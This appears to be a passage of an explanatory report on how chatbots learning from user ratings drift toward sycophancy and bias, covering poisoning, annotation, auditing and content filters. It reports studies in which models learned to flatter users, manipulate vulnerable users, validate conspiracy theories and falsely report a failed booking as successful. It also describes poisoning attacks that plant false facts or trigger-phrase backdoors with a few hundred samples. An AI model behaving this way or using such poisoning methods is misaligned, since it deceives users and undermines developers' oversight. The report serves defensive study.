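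People react to flattery differently. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users were irritated by constant praise, and one proposed bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and said it helped them. What a model learns from ratings therefore depends on which of these users submit them.

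Users' questions can also contain the error. Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions in about 23% of the messages that asked about treatment. In these, users ask, for example, whether a particular drug will work for their condition rather than which drug would be best. Two clinicians checked 75 of these questions. One judged the treatment inappropriate in 26 and the other in 28, but they agreed on only 18, or 24%. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly one treatment message in twenty is a leading question about a treatment that both clinicians would consider inappropriate. A user who is told yes will probably be pleased, at least until the treatment fails. Users usually rate the answer before then, and they sometimes thank a chatbot for work that turns out to have failed.

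When a chatbot learns from thumbs ratings, the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect this arrangement produces the most sycophantic reward models, because a rater who shares the misconception in a question will favour the answer that repeats it. They suggest independent raters would weaken the effect. They haven't tested this conjecture, but it would help explain why Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation so much more than Community Alignment's annotators did. The two groups also differed in other ways, including what the researchers asked them to judge.

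### Feedback loops

A chatbot's answers influence what its users believe and write, and the developer may train the next version on that writing. If the chatbot confirms a rumour and the user repeats it in a later message, the training data then contains the rumour in a human's words. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found conversations in which users had apparently adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and had acted on them. People who enjoy having their views confirmed are also more likely to come back, so they can supply a growing share of the data.

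Repeated training compounds the effect of a reward gap. In the example above, one round of training raised the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 40%. If the gap stays the same, a second round raises the rate to 65% and a third to 83%.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users, talking with the model and giving its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use when a user wanted to hear that, and claimed that a travel booking had succeeded when it had failed. It also learned to agree with even the most extreme political views that users expressed.

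Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from details of their character and gave bad advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. Williams and colleagues had to decide how their simulated users would react, and they admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows that such rewards can teach targeted manipulation to a model that started out well behaved, but not how often real users give them.

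No study has shown a feedback loop as clearly in a commercial chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common among rated Claude interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. They list feedback loops as one possible contributor, since a new model can change who uses the chatbot and who rates it. But users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the researchers couldn't separate these causes.

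Stored memory can create a quicker loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user just before a question that invited the model to agree with something it shouldn't. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so notes about real users, which may be sparser, could have a different effect.

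### Do the errors average out?

An obvious objection is that a popular chatbot has millions of users, and their mistakes should cancel. This is right for some mistakes. Write the error in one user's rating as b + e, where b is a skew that all users share and e is that user's own error. Assume that the individual errors are independent of each other, average zero, and have a standard deviation of σ. Then for the average of n ratings

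expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks as more people rate, but the first doesn't depend on n. If σ is 1 and b is 0.2, going from 100 users to 10,000 cuts the typical random error from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves the skew at 0.2. With more ratings, the developer's estimate therefore settles on a value that is off by 0.2.

Majority votes behave similarly. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of spotting a false answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding voters will lower that figure further.

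Both studies that bear on this found that the problem remains when many ratings are combined. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had five people judge each pair of answers about a misconception, and even the majority picked the truthful answer less reliably when the misconception was harder. The judges weren't the users who held the false belief, though they also had no internet access, which would have helped them. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited ratings in their analysis, so that no random error is left. The ratings can still reward agreement, because they reflect what the raters prefer.

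Opposite opinions don't necessarily cancel out either. Suppose one user calls a politician a crook, another calls the same politician a hero, and both reward the chatbot for agreeing. Their views may balance in the data, but as Shapira and colleagues point out, both ratings teach the model to agree with whoever is asking.

Averaging can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 3% of raters belong to a minority that an answer stereotypes, and all of them mark it down, while 80% of everyone else likes it. Their objections lower its overall approval only from 80% to about 78%. The people best placed to notice prejudice may therefore have the fewest votes. The experiments on ratings have mostly measured agreement with false or unwise claims, not stereotypes, so there is less direct evidence for this claim about prejudice.

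### Deliberate poisoning

Honest errors don't always average out. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough pool of good data would dilute deliberate ones. Their attacker, like an ordinary user, could send messages and rate the replies, but couldn't write the replies or change the training data directly. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones and used them for preference training on models with 7 billion weights.

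In one test, the attacker tried to spread false but plausible financial news. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement in 34% of two-option questions. After training on 2,000 samples, a tenth of them poisoned, it did so in 80.7%. With just 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 clean ones, it still did so in 73%. The model's scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only for a loss of ability would have missed the attack.

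The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training samples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original knowledge and didn't repeat the false facts. In a preliminary run with 10,000 samples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of free-form answers. People normally ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice results overstate the danger of planting a false fact this way.

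Insecure programming habits were easier to plant. After training on the standard mixture of 2,000 samples, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its free-form coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, a prejudice already present in the model's training text may be easier to bring out than an invented fact, though they didn't test this.

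Hillel and colleagues argue that 10,000 clean samples offered so little protection because the poisoned samples all push the weights in the same direction, while most of the clean ones concern other subjects and push in unrelated directions. A thousand sincere ratings of recipes and emails contain no information about whether a stock index fell. Protection depends on how many samples deal with the same subject as the false one and contradict it. There may be plenty of these for the capital of Australia and none for a small company or a private individual. A chatbot could learn a false rumour in the same way if a few hundred people sincerely believe it.

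*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a larger scale. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples, adding poisoned samples that trained the model to comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data.

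These planted behaviours depend on a phrase that hardly ever appears in clean data, so almost nothing in that data counteracts them. Changing what a model says about a well-known subject could take many more samples. Souly and colleagues also let the attacker write the training examples, which someone clicking thumbs-up can't do. In one of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. They didn't check whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

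Neither study shows what would happen to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The training method also matters. When they switched from their main method to another common one, the figure for multiple-choice questions was only about 11%, although they describe the two results as comparable. Outsiders generally don't know how many ratings a company accepts from one account, whether it discards near-identical conversations, or how much weight it gives ratings relative to other rewards. A company that looks for matching samples should easily catch a hundred from a single account, but would have much more trouble if they came from a hundred accounts.

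## What can human supervisors catch, and at what cost?

People can catch biased or misleading content at three points. They label samples of conversations, which developers use to train models and test filters. They audit the filters by reading some of what was passed and some of what was blocked. They also decide whether to release a new version and whether to withdraw it if it causes problems. A human reader can recognise a veiled insult or a half-truth, but people read slowly and often disagree, and some of the work harms them.

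### From guidelines to a final label

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that immigrants cheat on their taxes, the chatbot agrees, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. Before training on this conversation, the developer wants annotators to decide whether the reply treats a group unfairly. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, collected advice from more than 30 people who had run labelling projects at Bloomberg, the financial data company. A careful procedure along these lines has six steps:

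1. One person writes the guidelines and keeps them up to date. They define each label and illustrate it with examples, including awkward ones. A user who quotes the claim about immigrants in order to criticise it needs a different label from a user who is making it.
2. A few annotators try the guidelines on a small batch, and the manager rewrites whatever confused them.
3. Several annotators label each conversation without consulting each other. Giving each of them a differently ordered queue makes it harder to compare notes.
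4. The manager mixes in "gold" items, whose correct labels are already known, and makes them look like all the others. Tseng and colleagues recommend that these make up at least 5% of the work.
5. A majority vote settles most conversations.
6. The rest go to an expert.

An annotator who labels 200 conversations a day would see about ten gold items. An annotator who picked between two labels at random would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1% of the time. But one who marked everything as harmless would get every harmless gold item right, so the set needs plenty of harmful ones. The gold items also have to resemble the content that annotators are meant to catch. Some of the ten researchers whom Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* warned that unrepresentative gold items will miss the same mistakes every time.

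If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote of five about 94%. As with users' ratings, voting helps less when people make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people judged factual accuracy, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

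Experts are expensive, so it matters which items they review. For *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, two experts labelled every item independently and a senior annotator settled their differences. *Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of large models, recommends a cheaper method in which experts label alone, then discuss only selected items. Tseng and colleagues recommend that a manager also check some of the items annotators agree on, since annotators can all misread the guidelines in the same way.

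### What agreement measures

Developers usually judge labels by how often annotators agree, but the raw percentage can mislead when bad conversations are rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 50 as prejudiced, with 25 flagged by both. They give the same label to 950 conversations, so they agree 95% of the time. An annotator who flagged nothing would also agree with either of them 95% of the time.

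Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.95. The other term, p_e, is the agreement to expect if each annotator still flagged 5% of the conversations but picked them at random. Both would then flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the conversations and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so p_e is 0.905. This gives

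κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The annotator who flags nothing scores exactly 0. The two experts who labeled ADRA-Bank agreed 96.05% of the time, only slightly more than in this example, but their kappa was 0.89 because chance would have produced much less agreement on their labels.

Judgements about chatbot conversations can be harder. For *EMBRACE* (2025), annotators who had passed qualifying tests labelled conversations between people and an assistant. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.63 on how certain the assistant sounded, but only 0.51 on whether it supported the user's claim, which is roughly what a developer needs to know to find sycophancy. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends measuring agreement on at least about 500 items. If 5% of conversations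 are bad, those 500 contain only about 25 bad ones.

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong, for example if they both think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources, and the fix depends on the source. An annotator may have ignored the instructions (error), or the instructions may not cover the case (ambiguity). The conversation may lack the information needed to label it, for instance if the user refers to a joke from an earlier chat (impossibility). The label may depend on the annotator's own values (subjectivity). Or the wrong kind of annotator may have labeled it (identity), as when a paid worker lets an AI model answer a question about what people prefer.

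Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers mistook widespread disagreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which does nothing to clarify an ambiguous task. One way to tell carelessness from real disagreement is to show annotators the same item again later. Annotators who change their answer may have made a mistake, while those who repeat it may hold a different opinion. Hardly anyone does this check; only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported it.

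### How much people can read

Auditors can't read everything, so they start with a random sample. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of about 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that annotators took 54 seconds on average to label an excerpt of about 600 characters. At that speed, one person needs about 45 hours to label 3,000 excerpts, and five annotators per excerpt need about 225 hours in total. For a fault in 1 of 100,000 conversations, the same 95% chance requires about 300,000 excerpts, which would take one person 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Many real conversations are far longer than 600 characters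 and would take longer to read.

All this assumes that readers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they have to read 6,000 conversations instead of 3,000.

Finding a fault also doesn't remove it. If a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, a fault in 1 of 1,000 affects 10,000 of them, and an auditor who reads 3,000 at random will find about three. If the auditor finds none, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations, which could still be thousands a day. Reading a random sample can reveal a fault, but software has to find the other cases.

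Auditors can find faulty conversations much faster if they choose which ones to read. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million have a certain fault, and a filter flags 10,000 conversations, including 600 of the faulty ones. Since 6% of the flagged conversations have the fault, auditors who read about 50 of them have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But the other 400 faulty conversations are among the 990,000 that the filter didn't flag, and auditors would need to read about 7,400 of those to have the same chance of seeing one.

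Measuring a filter's recall takes much more reading than measuring its precision. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 conversations and passes a million. Auditors read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 60 bad ones, then read 10,000 of the passed conversations and find 4. Scaling up gives about 600 bad conversations caught and 400 missed, a recall of 60%. But because the estimate of missed conversations rests on only four cases, the true number could plausibly be anything from about 110 to 1,000. That puts the recall anywhere between 37% and 85%, so after 11,000 readings the developer still doesn't know whether the filter catches most of the bad material.

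If the filter blocks conversations outright, auditors should also read a sample of the blocked ones to see what the model is missing. For example, the filter might be discarding complaints about prejudice because they quote prejudiced remarks.

### Whose judgement the label records

Even with clear guidelines, who the annotators are affects what they flag. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States how toxic various posts would be to the group each post mentioned. The eight groups included women, Muslims, and Black and Asian people. Six people rated each post, three from that group and three from outside it.

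The two halves disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Some labels also changed when annotators could see a comment before the post and a reply after it. Language models wrote the posts and the added comments, so the rate of disagreement may be different for real conversations. Suvarna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators' expertise and prior beliefs affected their labels.

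A majority vote can hide such disagreement. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and the developer assigns five at random to each item, 77% of these panels will include nobody from the group, and about one in a thousand will have a majority from it. Suvarna and colleagues therefore recruit annotators from the group in question and treat their ratings as the standard. That seems right for judging whether a post insults somebody, though members of a group also disagree with each other. A developer could instead keep every label and train on the distribution of labels. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought their items were ambiguous but still had to give one label, because the next step in the process required a single answer.

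### Help from AI

AI models label much faster than people, so having a person confirm a model's suggested labels could save time, but the suggestions can also sway the person's judgment. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 annotators, who sorted excerpts from community discussions into themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The annotators' majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed when they couldn't see its suggestions and 81 to 87% when they could, even if the screen stated that the suggestions came from AI. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster, though an extra question about the suggestions may have taken up some of their time.

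The new labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with unaided annotators and 0.79 when they compared it with annotators who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tests a filter on labels the filter itself suggested can expect a similarly flattering result. Labeling these themes required interpretation, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved the labels. Experts might also resist suggestions better than the crowdworkers did.

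A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness on safety tasks. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of AI help tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. In a hypothetical example, an AI judges 90 of 100 conversations correctly, and a person working alone judges 75 correctly, including 6 of the 10 that the AI got wrong. With the AI's help, the same person might judge 88 correctly but only 2 of those 10. The person would be more accurate overall but would miss more of the AI's errors, which are what an auditor is there to catch.

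Supervisors can divide the work between people and the AI instead of having a person check the AI's answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, well ahead of the human raters. The researchers then gave people only the 280 items on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. People did better than the AI on those items, and the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. But a person never sees the items on which the AI is confidently wrong. The gain was also small. Across eight datasets, Shi and colleagues found that the combinations they tried added little on average to what the better of the two, people or AI, achieved alone.

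A simpler precaution would be to have auditors record their own judgement before they see the filter's output. *Thomson* recommends this order for human experts who might otherwise influence each other, and the same reasoning applies to influence from a machine. Schroeder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing several possible labels or the model's confidence instead of a single set of suggestions.

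### Harm to the people who read

People who look for abuse have to read it. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 content moderators in several countries and followed a smaller American sample over time. In both groups, roughly a quarter or more had probable post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture tended to be more depressed, so the amount of disturbing material they see isn't the only thing that matters for their mental health.

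The labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), and reported trauma, substance dependency and exploitative contracts. Interviews like these show what can happen but not how often, because people who agree to talk may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) calls for more reliable measurement, especially in the countries where people do this work. Much of the evidence comes from social media, where moderators also see violent images and video, so reading chatbot conversations could be less harmful, though it probably still carries some risk.

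Targeted sampling makes this worse because it concentrates the bad material. In the example above, an auditor who reads 500 conversations a day finds a faulty one every other day if they are chosen at random, but 30 a day if they are flagged. If the fault is abuse, reading the flagged conversations is much harder on the auditor. Employers can limit daily exposure and mix in ordinary conversations, but then each auditor catches less.

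### Approving and reversing a new version

A developer can also test the finished model, whatever data went into it. Most start by asking every version a fixed set of questions. To look for bias, testers can ask for advice about two people who differ only in, say, religion, and compare the answers. To look for sycophancy, they can use the Canberra test described earlier and others like it. Repeating the same questions shows what has changed since the last version, but it only finds faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for the GPT-4o update, and it overruled the testers who felt something was off.

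In a limited rollout, the developer first gives the new version to a small share of users. If 1% of the ten million daily conversations use it, a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations affects 100 a day instead of 10,000. Somebody still has to notice the fault, and few users may complain. Users reacted negatively in about 2% of the health conversations described earlier, and at that rate the developer would get two complaints a day. Complaints are even less likely to reveal flattery, so monitoring needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, such as how often the model accepts a false claim in a random sample of conversations.

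Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With online updating, there may be no earlier version unless the developer saves copies regularly. If a company instead trains in batches, releasing a version every five hours, and takes three days to notice a fault, it will have released about 14 more versions by then. Rolling back discards everything useful that those versions learned. The bad conversations also stay in the training pool unless somebody removes them, so the next version may learn the same thing again.

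Removing one thing a model has learned while keeping the rest is much harder, because no single weight contains it. The most reliable method is to go back to a version from before the model learned it and repeat the training without the bad records. That takes another training run, and the developer has to know which records caused the problem. Training the existing model on the right answer takes less computing, but it may only fix the wordings used in the new training, and it can disturb other things the model knows.

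Stored notes are easier to correct, if someone corrects the stored record itself. In *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026), Park, a doctoral student in South Korea, described a test with 44 facts that users had later replaced. Deleting the old line from the model's input at first worked as well as retracting it in the stored record. On the next turn, the old line came back in 31 of the 44 cases when it had been deleted only from the input, and in none when it had been retracted in the record.

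### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* of the Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article also calls for protection against data poisoning where appropriate. It doesn't specify how many conversations people must read or how good a filter must be.

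The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, since Schroeder and colleagues' annotators followed the suggestions even when they knew that an AI had made them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias.

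Most chatbots fall outside these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the main high-risk uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice. A second category covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. A chatbot that ranks job applicants could well be high-risk. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it learns from its users, so the rule on feedback loops would probably not have applied to Tay or the GPT-4o update.

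High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass it again after a substantial modification. For most of the listed uses, the company does this check itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, changes from continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the company planned and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits online updating well, but it is less clear whether it covers a company whose staff select conversations and train a new version every few months.

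None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company's chatbot could therefore keep learning from its users for years without coming under the rules, if what it learns doesn't count as a significant design change.

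## How do filters detect abusive and prejudiced content?

People can read only a small share of a chatbot's conversations, so software has to sort the rest before training. The newest filters catch far more abuse than older ones, at least in English. They are less reliable when a message is prejudiced but polite, and many still flag harmless messages that mention a minority group.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

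The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any message containing a listed term. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But people can use the same word to attack a group or to defend it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives an example from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech filters. The set includes "We fought hard for queer rights" and an insult that uses the word "queer", and a word list has to flag both or neither.

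A trained classifier learns from messages that annotators have labelled. It gives each message a score s between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ]

where y is 1 if the annotators called the message abusive and 0 if they didn't. For a message they called abusive, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. A classifier can pick up phrases that nobody thought to list, but it also picks up the annotators' mistakes.

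*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The service closes on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help in moving to another.

The newest kind of filter is a general language model that applies a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that joins an instruction, the policy and the message into one prompt, then uses the model's probability of answering "violation" as the score. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy, which *SingGuard* (2026) contrasts with a classifier whose labels are fixed. The filter in *LPG* (2026) also returns the number of each rule that a message breaks, which makes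 its decisions easier to check.

How well a model moderates content depends partly on how detailed its policy is. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a short description of each label roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a model trained for safety checks, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

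This kind of filter is also expensive. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, many of which included images. At that price, checking ten million conversations a day would cost about $120,000 a day. A developer could save money by running a cheap classifier first and sending only the doubtful cases to the larger model.

### From a score to a decision

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the developer acts. If s is the true probability that a message is abusive, and the only choice is to drop the message or keep it, it makes sense to drop it when

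s > C_drop / (C_drop + C_miss)

C_drop is the harm from losing a harmless message, and C_miss is the harm from training on an abusive one. If C_miss is nine times C_drop, the threshold is 0.1.

Developers also have other options:

- They can drop only part of a sample. In an experiment on medical text, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that about half of what a filter removed by discarding whole documents wasn't medical. A long conversation with one insult in it poses the same problem.
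- They can relabel the sample. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers put a marker for "toxic" or "non-toxic" in front of each document before training on it, so that the model could learn the difference.
- They can rewrite it. According to *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on rewritten text were much less toxic, though they wrote slightly worse.
- They can down-weight it, for instance by multiplying its loss by 1 − s. A message that scores 0.3 then counts for 70% of a normal one. The weight can also reflect the user's whole record.
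- They can keep it as an example of what to avoid, paired with a better reply in preference training.

The formula for the threshold only works if the scores are real probabilities, and often they aren't. Abuse is rare, so developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and harmless messages to give it enough examples of both. Its scores are then far too high for ordinary traffic. They can be corrected with

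true odds = odds from the score × (share abusive ÷ share harmless)

If 2% of real messages are abusive, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. A message is more likely to be abusive than harmless only if it scores above 0.98.

The developers of Apertus, an open language model, trained their classifiers on balanced sets like this. But according to *Apertus* (2025), they used the scores only to rank documents, and dropped the 5% with the highest scores in each language. That avoids the problem with probabilities but assumes that the same share should be removed from every language. If 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least three-fifths of the dropped documents are harmless. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay.

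A badly chosen threshold can also make a good classifier perform badly. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of statements about minority groups. Given one hateful and one harmless statement, Perspective would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements, but the one used missed 75% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones.

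### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, 2% of them abusive, and its filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. The filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000 abusive messages, but it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 1,800 out of 6,700, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flagged messages are harmless.

A filter that wrongly flags 5% of good messages would do serious harm if the company banned every user it flagged. The same error rate may be acceptable for cleaning training data, since the developer loses those messages but cuts the share of abuse from 2% to 0.2%. It becomes a problem if the false flags are concentrated on particular people or subjects.

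Published tests can hide this effect because they often contain as many harmful examples as harmless ones. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, compared four filters on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. The last column below shows each filter's estimated precision if only 2% of conversations were harmful and its error rates stayed the same.

| Filter | Recall | Precision in the test | Estimated precision at 2% harmful |
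|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 32% | 95% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| NeMo Guardrails, with GPT-4o mini | 93% | 82% | 9% |
| Lattice, with GPT-4o mini | 93% | 90% | 16% |

These estimates are rough, and may be too low if the harmless test conversations were more borderline than everyday chat. Lattice also had an advantage because its rules were built from 100 labelled conversations in the same dataset. The table still shows how much more the language models with written rules caught than the word list did, and how many more harmless messages they could flag as a result.

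Majumdar and colleagues tested filters on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 27 of which they judged unsafe. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts (its recall), and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe (its precision). GPT-5.6 had a recall of 58% and a precision of 31%. Bluesky's own system made no false flags but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. With so few unsafe posts in the sample, these recall figures could easily be off by ten points or more. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which were unsafe, Gemini's precision rose to 88%.

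### Prejudice without abusive words

A stereotype may contain no slur. Hartmann and colleagues quote a statement from the ToxiGen dataset that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without an insult or the name of any group. When they audited five commercial filters in 2024, the filters missed 33% to 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and 22% to 55% of those in a set of real posts that contained a lot of implied prejudice. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful statements.

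A set of messages can also be prejudiced when no single message in it is objectionable. Suppose that 6% of the messages mentioning one nationality also mention crime, compared with 2% for another. Each message might be an accurate report of a real event. But a model that learns from all of them will associate the first nationality with crime three times as strongly. A filter that scores one message at a time can't detect this.

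The developer has to test the dataset as a whole, for example by computing

ratio = share of group A's messages with the word ÷ share of group B's messages with the word

for many words and pairs of groups. A person then has to decide which large ratios are a problem, since "pregnant" should appear more often with women than with men. In the example, giving the first group's crime messages a weight of about 0.32 would bring their share down from 6% to 2%. No message has to be dropped.

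The same kind of count can show why a filter is biased. Hartmann and colleagues found that in HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on these sentences can do well by treating the group's name as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an older dataset in which 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author. A classifier trained on tweets like these may learn one person's habits rather than what racism looks like in general.

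### Harmless messages about minorities

Researchers have known about such false flags for years. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a group's name can become a false sign of toxicity if it appears too often in abusive training examples. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the annotators, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

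A group-swap test measures this directly. The tester takes a neutral sentence, changes only the word for the group, and compares the scores:

gap = average of [ score with the minority term − score with the majority term ]

Hartmann and colleagues tested 34 pairs of terms in about 26,000 pairs of template sentences and 9,000 based on real posts. The filters gave most minority groups higher hate scores than the corresponding majority, and the gap was largest for LGBTQ+ people. For "gay" the gap averaged 0.24, so a harmless sentence about a straight person that scored 0.30 would score about 0.54 with "gay" in it, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's filter had the smallest gaps overall. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white", so a filter can also be too lenient towards text about a group.

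The test works best on short, plain sentences, because swapping a word in a longer text can change its meaning. The test also can't measure how often a filter misses hate that names no group. Measuring that requires harmful examples as well as harmless ones that resemble them.

Sabadin and colleagues ran such a test on five filters in eleven languages. The harmless sentences included replies to hate speech, ordinary swearing and plain mentions of a group. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table below covers four of the filters. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of hateful ones missed.

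| Language | Word list | Trained classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
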